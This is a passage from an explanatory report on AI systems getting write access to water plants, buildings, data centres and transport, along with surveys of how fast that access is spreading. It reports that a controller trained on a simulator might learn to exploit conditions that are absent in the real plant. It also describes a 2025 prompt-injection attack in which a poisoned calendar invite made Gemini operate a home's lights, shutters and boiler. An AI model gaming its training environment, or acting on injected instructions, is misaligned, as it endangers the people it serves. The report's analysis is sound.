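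Wastewater treatment offers larger savings. Bacteria that break down sewage need oxygen, and blowing air into the tanks often takes half or more of a plant's electricity. A conventional controller holds the oxygen at a setpoint. Machine-learning software can adjust that setpoint as the sewage's strength changes, while the conventional controller still runs the blowers. The supplier Xylem says its neural network cut the energy used for aeration by about 30% at Cuxhaven in northern Germany. If such software fails, the plant can return to a fixed setpoint, which will waste some electricity but keep the bacteria alive. Too little air for several hours is more serious, since the plant may release poorly treated water, and a bacterial population that dies off can take weeks to regrow.

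Chemical dosing leaves less room for error, because the treated water may go straight to people's taps. Engineers have used neural networks since the 1990s to predict how much coagulant, a chemical that makes dirt clump together, a batch of river water will need. An operator can use the prediction as advice, or software can use it to set the dosing pump directly. Researchers at Aalborg University have trained controllers for phosphorus removal on a simulation of a Danish wastewater plant. They found that a simulator could be very accurate one step ahead but accumulate errors over longer periods. A controller trained on it might therefore learn to exploit conditions that don't occur in the real plant.

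The best protection against a chemical overdose in water treatment is physical. A pump that can't deliver a dangerous dose even at full speed, or a day tank that holds only a small amount of chemical, limits the harm any program can do. Software limits can be missing, as they were at Oldsmar. A utility that adds a learned controller to a system without them is relying on the controller to keep doses safe.

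Leak-control systems range from software that only gives advice to software that adjusts valves itself. Software that detects leaks using sensors on the pipes only recommends where a crew should dig. Pressure control can reduce leaks directly, since less water escapes from a cracked pipe at lower pressure. Suppliers such as the British company i2O have for years sold systems that learn how much pressure an area loses at different flows and adjust the area's valve to match. A bad adjustment could leave people on high ground without water or firefighters with too little pressure, so these valves need a minimum setting that the learning software can't change.

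In South Bend, Indiana, software has opened and closed sewer valves since the early 2010s to make better use of spare capacity during storms. Small programs called agents trade capacity between pipes in a kind of market. The city reported that overflows into the river fell by more than 70%. The agents have write access but don't use a language model. If the software fails, the pipes still overflow into the river as they did before, which keeps sewage out of basements.

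In February 2025, the water company Veolia and the French AI developer Mistral announced a partnership to let staff use a language model to ask questions about a treatment plant's data in ordinary language. The stated purpose was to help staff understand and improve the plant's performance, which involves reading data and making recommendations. An assistant like this could later gain a tool for changing setpoints without any visible change to the chat window.

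### Large utilities and small ones

The named cases come mostly from large organisations. A learned controller needs sensors, years of records, pumps that respond to remote commands, and engineers who can tell when its choices are wrong. Most water systems don't have all of these. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and more than 90% of them serve 10,000 people or fewer. Some have a part-time operator who looks after several towns. AI can't control a pump that someone has to start by hand, and the lack of automation also protects the site from bad software.

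Roughly 8% of US community water systems supply more than 80% of the people served. If only the largest utilities adopted learned controllers, most customers could be affected even though most systems had none, so counting utilities would make the change look small.

Small utilities may also skip some of the stages that larger ones went through. Melbourne Water developed its own software and understood it, but a small town is more likely to rent a cloud service from a supplier that runs the same software for many customers. This could improve the town's water, because the service would monitor the plant all night, while an operator might visit only twice a week. But the town would have nobody to check the settings, and the operator might be an hour's drive away when the software failed. The towns that would benefit most from automatic control are often the least able to run a plant by hand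 for long. A supplier's mistake could also affect dozens of towns at once, as it could with a fleet of thermostats.

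## AI in buildings, data centres and logistics, 2025 and 2026

The owners of buildings and warehouses have let AI systems act alone more readily than power and water companies have, partly because mistakes usually do less harm. A wrong setpoint in an office usually makes people too hot or too cold, while one in a waterworks or on a power line can do far more damage. Several suppliers now also sell building and warehouse owners agents that can adjust equipment.

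### How a building management system works

The control system in a large building is called a building management system (BMS). Small controllers in plant rooms and ceilings do the job that the PLC does at the town's tank. A central server holds the schedules and setpoints, shows operators what is happening and sends new values to the controllers.

On a summer morning, the server might start a chiller and the fans at seven. The fans blow air across pipes of chilled water. The server gives each fan unit's controller a target air temperature, perhaps 13°C, and the controller opens or closes a water valve to hold it. Flaps in the ducts let more or less air into each room. The server can also switch lights on a schedule or in response to motion sensors. Doors usually have a separate system, which checks each card against a list and releases the lock if the card is on it, but owners often link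 the two systems so that the first person to arrive turns on the lights.

An AI product normally works above all this, changing the schedules and setpoints and leaving the valves and flaps to the local controllers. Several protections work without the AI, although none of them keeps a room from getting stuffy. A thermostat stops the fans if the air near a water pipe approaches freezing, a chiller shuts itself down when its pressure gets too high, and a fire alarm can stop the fans and release the doors regardless of the BMS.

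### Products that adjust buildings

Trane, which supplied the building controls for DeepMind's trials, has since bought BrainBox AI, whose software adjusts heating and cooling without human approval. Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS Collaborate to Accelerate Energy Efficiency and Building Decarbonization* (2025) reports that this software cut energy use by nearly 15% at three grocery warehouses, and that Amazon planned to install it at more than 30 sites. Trane Technologies' *How Sajid Combines AI and Ambition to Transform Energy Efficiency at Scale* says that BrainBox AI also controls equipment in thousands of Dollar Tree stores.

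In August 2026 Johnson Controls, another large supplier of building systems, launched software that continuously adjusts fans and air-handling units. Johnson Controls (2026) reports that the software made thousands of automatic changes for each piece of equipment at one customer, the German software company DATEV. A separate assistant takes spoken or written requests and carries out workflows that people have approved.

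Agents from two other suppliers can go further if the customer lets them. Climate Control News' *Willow live in 47 countries* (2026) describes "control agents" that test equipment and adjust it for schedules or occupancy. Each customer decides whether Willow's agents only recommend changes or also make them, and people can override or reverse the agents' actions. Honeywell's new platform has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, according to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026). Honeywell was testing it at six sites in October 2026, including a hotel in Dubai, a shopping centre in Singapore and the campus of the chip company NVIDIA.

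These figures can't be added together because Trane counts stores, Willow counts countries, and Honeywell's figure of more than 300,000 covers every site with its equipment, almost none of which had the new agents. The Dollar Tree stores are the largest group of buildings here that a supplier describes as under AI control. They are small and fairly similar, with simple heating and cooling units, so repeating an installation is much easier than in thousands of different office towers.

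Two customers can buy the same agent and give it different levels of authority, so the product's name isn't enough to tell how much it has. Johnson Controls' published contract terms for its agents make the customer responsible for deciding how much human supervision the agents need and for documenting when an action requires approval. The supplier of a building agent may therefore not know how closely it is supervised.

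### What independent tests found

The most informative independent test took place in a Las Vegas courthouse. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, tried software from the company Nantum AI there and reported the results in *GEB Software with Supervisory Control* (2026). Trained models predicted when the building's electricity demand would peak. Fixed rules then reduced it in stages, first by cooling the building in advance, then letting the supplied air get warmer, and finally slowing the fans. The courthouse used 4.3% less energy than in 2021, a modest saving in a building that was already efficient. In response to three simulated requests from the grid, it cut its demand by an average of 8%.

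The building's occupants were less satisfied with the software. At first the air pressure in the ducts was too low, the building felt muggy, and someone had to override the software. The maintenance team received more calls about hot and cold rooms and eventually asked GSA to disable it. The team liked how the software timed morning warm-ups, and its graphs helped them find pumps that were running too much. GSA concluded that courtrooms were a poor choice for this technology and that early systems of this type probably need a person in the loop.

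Nantum AI also supplies the technology behind Johnson Controls' new product. DATEV reportedly saved nearly 10% of the energy its air systems used, with no comfort complaints. The two savings may be similar as a share of total energy use, since if moving air took a third of a building's energy, saving 10% of that would save about 3% of the total. The difference in complaints may be because an office tolerates more variation than a courtroom, or because the supplier chose a customer with good results for its press release.

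In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 papers on tests of advanced heating and cooling control in real buildings, and judged that 71% had used methods that could give unreliable results. They recommend testing for at least a week, and preferably a month, because a few days of mild weather can look like a saving. In the more reliable studies, the average cost saving was 13% in commercial buildings and 16% in homes. Most of these systems planned ahead with a mathematical model of the building, and only 16 of the papers tested reinforcement learning, so the averages are a rough guide to what learned controllers save. Only 13 papers discussed installation and maintenance costs.

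An earlier review of commercial buildings, *What have we learned from field demonstrations of advanced commercial HVAC control?*, found that longer tests and tests of whole buildings tended to report smaller savings, which fits the GSA result.

Owners can also save a lot of energy without AI. *Enter the AHU (36th Chamber of ASHRAE)* examined buildings where engineers had reprogrammed the ordinary controls to follow current industry practice. The median saving was 18% of heating and cooling energy, more than the savings claimed for most of the AI products above. The comparison isn't exact, because any change can save more in a badly programmed building. But it suggests that some of the savings credited to AI come from replacing poor schedules and setpoints, which a competent engineer could also do. The AI products have the advantage that they keep adjusting the controls after an engineer would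 have finished.

### Language models in buildings and homes

The published research on language models in buildings is well behind the suppliers' claims. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies published between 2023 and March 2026. Only four were pilots, none described sustained operation, and the review rated none of the systems as ready for industry to adopt. Of the 15 studies about control, 12 used only simulations. One paper on a hospital's chillers was presented as a field study, but its tests were run in a simulation based on the hospital's plant.

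The main exception is a pair of papers on a real office, where a language model used sensor readings, heat maps and workers' comments to set the temperature. The two test periods lasted about seven and a half weeks in total, with people supervising, and the reported energy saving was 47.9%. A short trial in one office is weak evidence of what other buildings would save. The review ended before Willow and Honeywell announced their agents, and as Neubauer and colleagues note, journals lag behind engineering practice. The review's conclusion that nobody had demonstrated lasting operation is well supported up to March 2026. Whether it still held in December depends on what Willow's customers allow its agents to do, which the company doesn't publish.

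Language models may spread write access in buildings more by helping to install control software than by controlling equipment themselves. Every building has hundreds or thousands of data points with cryptic names, often in old, poorly documented systems. Before outside software can run the fans, someone has to work out which name belongs to which fan. Neubauer and colleagues report that this work often costs more than the projected energy savings, and consider cleaning up the names one of the most promising near-term uses of language models. Johnson Controls says its automated setup, which doesn't necessarily use a language model, shortens the job by up to 95%, from months to days. If that is even roughly right, the labour that has kept AI out of many older buildings is disappearing, for ordinary learned controllers as well as for agents.

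AI has more direct control in homes than in offices. A person can ask Google's *Gemini for Home* to turn off every light except those in the home office, and the language model works out which switches to change. It needs no approval beyond the request. The devices are simple and the owner is usually nearby, so most mistakes are obvious and easy to undo.

In August 2025 researchers demonstrated in a Tel Aviv apartment that hidden instructions could make Google's Gemini assistant operate devices without the residents asking. The lights went out, the shutters on the living-room and kitchen windows rolled up, and a boiler came on, according to OODA Loop's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite*. The researchers had told Google about the flaws in February, and Google said it had fixed them, according to Android Authority (2025). ChannelNews' *Gemini AI Hijacked via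 Google Calendar in Smart Home Attack* reports that updates in June improved the detection of such instructions and required users to confirm high-risk actions.

The assistant had permission to control the apartment's lights, shutters and boiler, and nothing exceeded a limit, but it acted on the wrong person's request. Asking for confirmation helps only if the software correctly recognises which actions are risky, and that can depend on the circumstances. Switching off a light, for example, is harmless unless someone is on the stairs. The agents that companies sell for offices and airports are designed to read manuals, maintenance records and staff requests, so they could in principle also follow the wrong person's instructions, but with bigger equipment.

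### Cooling, power and computing load in data centres

Since Google let a learned controller run its cooling, other companies have developed similar systems. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes a Japanese trial, starting in July 2026, in which software predicts how hot the servers will get and adjusts the cooling in advance. Such prediction has become more valuable as AI chips have become hotter. Many new data centres pipe liquid directly to the chips, and if the flow stops, operators have far less time to react than with air cooling.

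The same plumbing can leak, and a good response may involve stopping computing jobs, cutting power to a rack and closing a valve. NVIDIA (2026) presents its Mission Control software as a way to coordinate computing, power and cooling in such facilities. A leak response doesn't need a trained model, and a fixed rule is probably better because weighing up options could delay the response while water drips onto electrical equipment. But an agent could easily be added later to software that links all three systems.

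A newer use of AI changes how much electricity the computers themselves consume. The start-up Emerald AI makes software that slows or pauses computing jobs when the grid is short of power:

1. The grid operator or utility asks for a reduction of a certain size for a certain time.
2. The software estimates how much power each job is using and how much slowing it would save.
3. It slows or pauses jobs whose owners have agreed to this in advance, and leaves the others alone.
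4. When the request ends, it brings the jobs back to full speed.

Coskun (2025) gives the agreed limits on slowing jobs in the first trial, in Phoenix, Arizona. There were four types of job. One type couldn't be slowed at all, and the others could lose up to 10%, 25% or 50% of their average speed over three to six hours. If power use fell in proportion to speed, a cluster running equal amounts of each type could cut its power use by only about 21%. In practice, power usually falls faster than speed, so a cluster can often save more. On a hot day in May 2025, the 256-chip cluster in Phoenix cut its power use by 25% for three hours, according to NVIDIA's *Emerald AI Showcases How Grid-Flexible AI Factories Unlock Latent Capacity*.

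A trial in London that December was more demanding. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* reports that a cluster of 96 chips received more than 200 simulated requests over five days and met all of them. The cluster reduced its demand by up to 40%, and in one test it cut demand by 30% in about 30 seconds. NVIDIA and National Grid's investment arm both own stakes in Emerald AI, so they had an interest in good results, although electricity meter readings are less open to interpretation than comfort surveys. The trial's small scale is a bigger source of uncertainty. The cluster probably drew about 0.2 MW, while the Virginia site where NVIDIA plans to use the software commercially will draw nearly 100 MW, around 500 times as much.

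Harder (2026), in *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers*, reports that Google has committed 1 GW of reducible demand under agreements with US utilities. That is nearly twice what California's home batteries delivered in their 2025 test, but Google's reduction has not yet been measured. The coalition, whose 20 members include Google, NVIDIA and Anthropic, wants flexible data centres to get faster connections to the grid. However, Trabish (2026), in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*, reported that data centres and utilities were still looking for common operating guidelines in June.

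A sudden rise or fall in electricity demand can disturb a grid. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia led about 60 data centres to switch to backup supplies, and the grid unexpectedly lost some 1,500 MW of demand. AI was not involved. The centres' protective equipment had all reacted to the fault in much the same way. Software that slows thousands of computing jobs on request could cause a similarly sudden change if it misread a signal or restored every job at once. Grid operators therefore have good reason to limit how fast a large site may change its demand, whatever software the site uses.

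### AI developers' own facilities

Google's general-purpose AI helps run the data centres it depends on. DeepMind's cooling controller is a separate, specialised system, but in May 2025 Google DeepMind disclosed that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Google's Gemini models, had written a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines. Google had been using the rule across its data centres for more than a year, and estimated that it recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity.

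Gemini wrote a short piece of code that now chooses a machine for each job, rather than making those choices itself. Engineers could read and test the code before they adopted it. Much like the language model in the first section that drafts a new program for the tank's PLC, Gemini in effect changed the control logic with human approval. The code affects where computers draw power and produce heat.

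NVIDIA uses agents on its own computing clusters. An engineer may have to look through several dashboards to find out why a training run has gone wrong, and NVIDIA (2026) describes agents that make this kind of work easier. Finding a fault requires access to data but not control over power or cooling.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from other companies, so another firm often owns the cooling and power controls. Anthropic's membership of the flexible-power coalition commits it to a policy but doesn't imply that its models control any equipment. Even Google's case is far from the self-sufficiency that Mueller considers necessary for an AI system to escape human control, because people still buy the electricity, repair the pumps and replace the chips.

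### Machines that move goods and people

Software has directed warehouse robots and port vehicles for decades, usually through ordinary optimisation. More recently, trained models have taken over parts of that work, and they do nearly all the driving in driverless taxis. The table gives the latest broad figure for each kind of machine, though some of the figures are several years old.

| Machine | Scale | What the software decides | What a person approves | What stops it |
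|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robots | Amazon alone had a million by mid-2025 | Which robot goes where, and by what route | Nothing for each trip | Obstacle sensors, fences and emergency stops |
| Automated ports | 53 container terminals in 2021, about 4% of world capacity | Where to stack a container and which vehicle fetches it | At many ports, the last part of a lift near a ship or truck | Collision sensors, fences and remote operators |
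| Driverless trucks | A few US highway routes in 2025, plus large fleets in mines | Steering, speed and braking | The routes and weather in which trucks may run | Backup brakes and steering, and a stop at the roadside |
| Driverless taxis | Waymo gave about 14 million rides in 2025 | All the driving | Some unusual manoeuvres, when the car asks | A stop at the roadside, or staff who suspend the service |
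| Rail dispatch | Tools on some busy networks | Which train should go first | Normally each change | Signals that block conflicting routes, and automatic brakes |
| Air traffic | Forecasts, runway monitoring and simulated trials | Very little in live traffic | Every instruction to a pilot | Collision warnings in the cockpit |

Amazon has robots at more than 300 sites and introduced a model called DeepFleet in 2025 to coordinate them. The company expects it to reduce their travel time by 10%. A typical mistake sends a robot on a longer route or causes a queue. When Fortune (2024) visited a large Amazon warehouse in Tennessee, one of the robot systems was down, and the main effect on the visitors was that their tour started late. Mistakes can occasionally do much more damage. In 2021 three robots collided at the British online grocer Ocado's warehouse in south-east London, and the resulting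 fire stopped deliveries for thousands of customers.

Ports have automated more slowly. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body that compiled the port figures in the table, found that automated terminals were generally no more productive than ordinary ones, so owners have little reason to hurry. The dockworkers' labour contract on the US East and Gulf coasts also rules out equipment that works without any human involvement, so owners there can't give software full authority even where its mistakes would cost little.

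In the spring of 2025, Aurora Innovation began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston with nobody on board. Within weeks, the truck maker asked for an observer in the driver's seat, and Aurora briefly put one back, although it said the truck didn't need one. Driverless trucks have operated in mines for much longer, because a mine's owner controls the roads and can keep other people off them.

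Driverless taxis operate among people who never agreed to take part. Waymo, the largest US operator, has staff who respond when a car requests guidance, but the car still drives itself. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some also requested confirmation from staff. Human approval worked well when a few cars needed it, but the power cut led hundreds to request it at once. Staff answered late, and stationary cars blocked streets until Waymo suspended the service.

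Stopping isn't always safe either. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked the person into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its programming required after a collision, and dragged the pedestrian about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, later ended the taxi business. A controller that returns to a fixed water temperature has a much easier fallback.

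Railways and air traffic services keep people in charge of each decision. Deutsche Bahn, the German railway, has used AI on suburban networks to suggest which train should go first after a delay, but dispatchers decide. In Britain, the air traffic service NATS has worked with universities on agents that direct simulated aircraft. Even a safe failure in air traffic control can have wide effects. In August 2023, NATS's conventional software received a flight plan it couldn't process, and both the main system and its backup shut down as designed. Controllers kept aircraft safely apart by limiting the number of flights, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

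### Do cheap mistakes explain who gets authority first?

A simple explanation for these differences is that owners grant authority soonest where errors do little damage, can be reversed and stay local. This fits many of the cases. Warehouse robots and building fans act without approval, while air traffic controllers approve every instruction. On the power grid, software forecasts and advises on the high-voltage network but directly controls thermostats and car chargers.

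Driverless taxis are the clearest exception. Their errors can kill people, yet their software has far more freedom than the tools that advise railway dispatchers. This is partly because a taxi company saves very little if it still has to pay a driver, whereas a cooling system that only gives advice can still save energy. Regulators could also compare the cars with human drivers by crashes per mile. Waymo still spent more than a decade testing first, so the possible harm may have delayed the transfer of authority without preventing it.

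Rail dispatch is an exception in the other direction, with less automation than the explanation predicts. Signals prevent most dangerous routes, so a bad suggestion usually causes only a delay. But delays spread across the network, and dispatchers are already in the control room, so automating one of their decisions saves little. The chemical plant at Yokkaichi doesn't fit the explanation well either. Mistakes there could be dangerous, but its owner gave software control of two valves because conventional automation had failed.

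The courthouse in Las Vegas shows that an AI system may lose the authority an owner has granted it even if its mistakes do little harm. The problems there were local, easy to reverse and mostly a matter of comfort, but the people who received the complaints didn't benefit from the lower demand on the grid. At Google and Amazon, the same company bears the consequences of a mistake and keeps the savings. That, together with an automatic fallback, seems to explain who adopted early at least as well as how little harm errors do, although there are too few cases to separate the two explanations.

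Whether an error stays local also depends on how many sites share the same software, as with small waterworks that rent control software from one supplier. A shop owner can reasonably consider a bad temperature setting a small problem, and only the supplier can see how many other shops it would affect at the same time.

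## How fast access is spreading

Supplier announcements can't show how quickly AI is gaining write access, because suppliers announce new AI installations far more readily than failed ones. Surveys of industrial companies seem a better source. Several since 2024 have found a lot of interest in AI and growing use of it, but none of their published results show how many sites give AI write access.

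### What would count as a rate

A rate of spread requires counting the same thing at least twice. For any level of authority, the share of sites at time *t* is

*s*(*t*) = sites where AI has at least that level of authority ÷ all sites of that kind

The rate is the change in that share divided by the time between the counts:

rate = (*s*(*t*₂) − *s*(*t*₁)) ÷ (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

Suppose a country has 10,000 waterworks. In January 2025, 200 of them let AI write setpoints on its own within fixed limits, and by January 2027 the number is 500. The share has risen from 2% to 5%, an average of 1.5 percentage points a year.

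A count of sites where AI has write access has to include sites with no AI and separate AI that can write from AI that only reads or recommends. A site has write access if AI has permission to write there, even if it has never done so. Weighting the sites by size also helps, because a few large utilities supply most people.

A survey also has to be large enough to detect the change. With 1,000 randomly chosen waterworks in each count, the measured rise would be 3 points, give or take about 1.6. With 175 in each, the uncertainty would be about 3.8 points, which is too large to reliably distinguish a 3-point rise from no change.

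### Companies that use AI

For its *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026), Cisco, which sells network equipment, asked more than 1,000 decision-makers in 19 countries which stage best described their organisation's use of AI in industrial operations. Of the respondents, 14% were exploring or piloting it, 25% had deployed it in a few areas, 41% had deployed it broadly across several sites, and 20% called their deployment mature. Cisco combines the last two groups to report that 61% are deploying AI at scale. The figure is 86% if deployment in a few areas also counts as live use.

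The four answers add up to 100%, but none of them fits companies that don't use AI and aren't considering it. Either Cisco left these companies out of the sample or they had no suitable answer to choose. The results also cover only companies with annual revenue above $100 million. About 44% of respondents worked in IT departments and about 3% in OT, so many may not have known what the AI at their plants was allowed to change.

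When Cisco asked companies which uses of AI they were "exploring or deploying", 67% of the mature group and 56% of those just starting included process automation. These figures don't separate exploring from deploying, and process automation could mean a learned controller on a boiler or software that fills in maintenance orders. Cisco writes that to expand their use of AI, companies will have to move from human approval towards machines making decisions for other machines, but it gives no figure for how many have done so.

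Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026) draws on just over 175 of the respondents. Of these, 62% were deploying AI at scale and 17% called their deployment mature. With a sample this small, the 62% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it doesn't show whether utilities are ahead of or behind other industries. The report also provides very little evidence about water utilities, because only about 1% of Cisco's full sample, around a dozen people, worked in water and wastewater, and the revenue threshold excludes nearly all small waterworks.

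Deloitte's *State of AI in the Energy, Resources, and Industrials Industry* (2026) covers equipment somewhat more directly. The consulting firm surveyed 591 business and IT leaders in August and September 2025 and found that 72% of their companies used "physical AI" at least to some extent, the highest share in any industry it surveyed. Deloitte suggests this may reflect the industry's focus on automation and robotics. A company with a single robot arm could presumably count as a user. Only 20% reported at least moderate use of AI agents, and an agent that handles invoices would count the same as one that adjusts a furnace.

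### Agents and write access

Only one of the surveys here, by the analyst firm Takepoint Research, gives a figure for agents in industrial systems specifically. According to Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), 5.0% of respondents had agentic AI in production and another 16.2% were piloting it. These figures cover agents for OT cybersecurity, not for running the process. The most common uses of AI in the survey were detecting threats and monitoring networks, which mainly require reading data. Some security agents can also act, like the one in Pogorelec's report that decides whether to reboot a live process, so the 5.0% may include some with write access. The announcement doesn't give that share or the sample size. Nozomi Networks, which sponsored the survey with two other organisations, sells security products for industrial networks.

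In the same survey, only 11.9% of respondents had formally reviewed which AI decisions could directly affect equipment, safety systems or plant operations. Some of the others may have no such AI to review. But many companies probably couldn't answer a question about write access accurately even if a survey asked, which limits what questionnaires can measure.

A SANS survey, presented with the security company OPSWAT in October 2026, comes closest to covering AI write access. The presentation's announcement, *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (SANS, 2026), lists among the topics the risk from "cloud-connected AI systems with write-back access to control systems". Write-back means that the AI sends values to the control system as well as receiving data from it. OPSWAT is probably the sponsor, since its director of product marketing was one of the two speakers, but the announcement thanks a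 sponsor without naming one.

SANS promised a paper with the results, but none appears to be publicly available. The announcement doesn't give the number of respondents or the wording of the question. The wording matters because the question may have asked whether people worry about write-back access, not whether they have it. Even a clear answer would cover only AI in the cloud, not a model running inside a PLC or an agent on an engineer's computer.

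### How 61% and 5% can both be true

A headline that 61% of companies use AI and another that 5% have agents in production seem to describe different industries. They can easily describe the same one. Imagine 100 companies, each with 20 sites:

| Companies | What their AI does | Part of the 61%? | Part of the 5%? | Can AI write? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | Inspects products or predicts machine failures at several sites | Yes | No | No |
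| 12 | Adjusts heating or cooling at five sites | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Predicts machine failures at several sites, while an agent sorts security alerts | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Adjusts cooling at one site | No | No | Yes |
| 22 | Forecasts demand at one site | No | No | No |
| 14 | Runs only in trials that can't affect equipment | No | No | No |

AI has write access at 15 of these companies, a figure missing from both headlines. That access covers 63 of all the companies' 2,000 sites (12 × 5 + 3), or about 3%. No company with an agent in production has given AI write access, but three companies outside the 61% have.

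Now suppose that a year later 28 of the first 44 companies also let AI adjust the cooling at five sites each. AI then has write access at 203 sites, or about 10%, which is more than three times as many as before, but both headlines stay the same.

### Questions asked more than once

No survey gives a good figure for a single year, so none gives a trend. The closest thing to a starting point is *SANS 2024 State of ICS/OT Cybersecurity* (Christopher, 2024), which surveyed more than 530 professionals and included questions about AI for the first time. It found that 10% used AI in both office and industrial networks, 19% were testing it in laboratories, 27% used it only in office IT, and 33% neither used nor tested it. The report's summary makes the narrower claim that the 10% use AI in their industrial security strategies.

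SANS's 10% in 2024 and Cisco's 61% in 2026 are not comparable, so they don't show that use grew sixfold. SANS asked mostly security staff about networks, while Cisco asked managers at large companies how far they had got with AI. The two surveys would have produced very different numbers even if nothing had changed between those years.

The 2024 SANS report also lists autonomous AI as 36% "in use" and 64% "planned". These are probably shares of the people who selected that technology, not of everyone surveyed, because the two percentages add up to 100% for every technology in the chart.

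SANS did repeat one relevant question, about cloud services. The share of respondents controlling engineering operations through cloud-hosted operator screens rose from 22.0% in 2023 to 31.6% in 2024. These screens aren't AI, but they give outside software a path to equipment, and AI could later use that path. The report doesn't give the number of people who answered, but every 2024 percentage in the table matches a whole number of people out of 95, so 31.6% is probably 30 people. With so few answers, the true increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 19 percentage points.

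Repeated surveys of AI itself may come soon. Takepoint Research's *AI in OT Cybersecurity Industry Survey 2026* (2026) mentions a first edition in 2024, but comparing the two editions would still only cover security tasks. New York's twice-yearly AI inventories could be more useful if they record write access, because the same utilities will answer each time.

### Reasons to expect slow spread

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. In industry, much of that change is the work of turning a successful trial into everyday use. According to Deloitte, a pilot can run for a few months with a small team and clean data, but a production system has to connect to old equipment, pass security reviews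 and work with unreliable sensors. A model that did well on a few machines may do worse on others.

This account suggests that Deloitte's respondents were too optimistic. In the autumn of 2025, 26% said that their company had put at least 40% of its AI experiments into production, and 59% expected to reach that point within three to six months, which would more than double the share by about March 2026. Deloitte hasn't published a follow-up, but people who run AI projects tend to underestimate how long they take.

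Christopher also notes in the 2025 SANS survey that many industrial systems have life cycles measured in decades. If equipment lasts 20 years and owners replace it at a steady pace, they replace 5% each year. If AI could arrive only with new equipment, the share of sites with AI could then rise by at most 5 percentage points a year and would take at least ten years to reach half. Cisco's results suggest that age is a bigger problem for utilities, where 32% of respondents named old infrastructure as an obstacle to AI, compared with 25% across all industries.

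Certification slows AI's access to safety systems. Equipment that performs a safety function often has to meet a standard such as IEC 61508, and changing its software can require a new assessment. This is a strong reason to expect independent safety systems to stay free of AI for years. Certification does much less to keep AI away from ordinary setpoints, which operators change all the time without certifying anything.

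Rules can slow adoption even when they don't mention AI. In the 2024 SANS survey, only 18% of energy-sector respondents used cloud services in industrial systems, about half the share in other sectors. Christopher attributes this to security standards for the North American grid that don't easily allow cloud use. This comparison is better evidence of slow adoption than most, because the sectors answered the same question in the same year.

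### Reasons to expect fast spread

Owners can often add AI without replacing equipment, which the calculation about equipment life doesn't take into account. A pump may last 20 years, but if it already accepts setpoints from a supervisory computer, its owner can put AI in control of it by changing only the supervisory software. Yokogawa's latest control system and the official connector for Ignition both add AI functions to platforms that plants already use. Old equipment is a much smaller barrier at sites that engineers automated years ago than at sites where someone still has to turn a valve by hand.

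Owners don't have to switch on the AI that an update makes available, and plants often delay updates until a planned shutdown. But owners may have limited power to refuse. Zorz reports from the 2026 SANS survey that only 10% of respondents could operate indefinitely if their main automation supplier disappeared, and 58% would become unable to operate within a year. If a supplier bundles AI functions with essential security fixes, its customers will probably end up with both.

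Staff shortages give owners a reason to adopt AI quickly. In the same survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay the response to an incident or create a severe risk. Muncaster adds that a third were deploying AI or automation to make up for possible shortages. The most common investment was in detecting threats and anomalies, so for now shortages seem to be increasing the use of AI for monitoring more than for control. That could change as operators retire, since software that only raises alarms still needs someone to respond to them. At Yokkaichi, the retirement of experienced operators was one reason for letting AI move the valves.

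Unsanctioned use is the hardest to measure because survey respondents may not know about it. Deloitte reports that the share of workers with company-approved AI tools in energy and industry rose from 25% to 57% in a year. These tools are mostly for office work, but they give many more engineers access to general-purpose AI, and some of those engineers can load programs into controllers.

Industrial networks often wouldn't stop an agent that someone had connected without permission. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports research by the security company Forescout, which found that industrial devices often share a network segment with other company equipment. In the 2025 SANS survey, 31% of respondents had no central inventory of the remote connections into their industrial systems. These findings don't measure how often employees connect AI to controls,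 but they suggest that many owners wouldn't notice if it were happening often.

### What each case predicts

In the slow case, the share of sites where AI has write access should rise by a few percentage points a year, with large companies and newly built plants leading. Most AI at older sites would still only recommend actions long after trials had succeeded. Deloitte found that 71% of the companies it surveyed planned to deploy agents within two years. By late 2027, many of those plans would have led only to pilots or to agents with no write access to the controls.

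If the fast case is right, access would spread in sudden jumps, as suppliers release updates that hundreds of customers start using within a year or two. Small sites would adopt AI almost as quickly as large ones because they would get it from the same suppliers. Technical checks of networks would also find AI access missing from owners' inventories. If the checks found very little such access, the argument from unsanctioned use would be much weaker.

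The argument that access is spreading slowly seems stronger for formal permission at dangerous sites, where reviews and regulation take time however good the software becomes, than for the technical means of access. A waterworks can install software in a week that would let AI change its setpoints, then spend three years deciding whether to allow it. Until it decides, a survey of formal permissions would correctly show that AI has no write access there, although changing one permission could grant it the same day.

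## AI enters the incident record, 2026

Surveys of owners cover only authorized access, but in 2026 AI also began to appear in reports of unauthorized access. Some of these reports describe attackers who used AI models as tools, others describe laboratory tests, and a growing number describe agents that broke into systems without being instructed to. A failed intrusion at a working water utility and a successful one in a laboratory are evidence for quite different things, though news coverage tends not to separate these kinds of reports.

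### The Monterrey water utility

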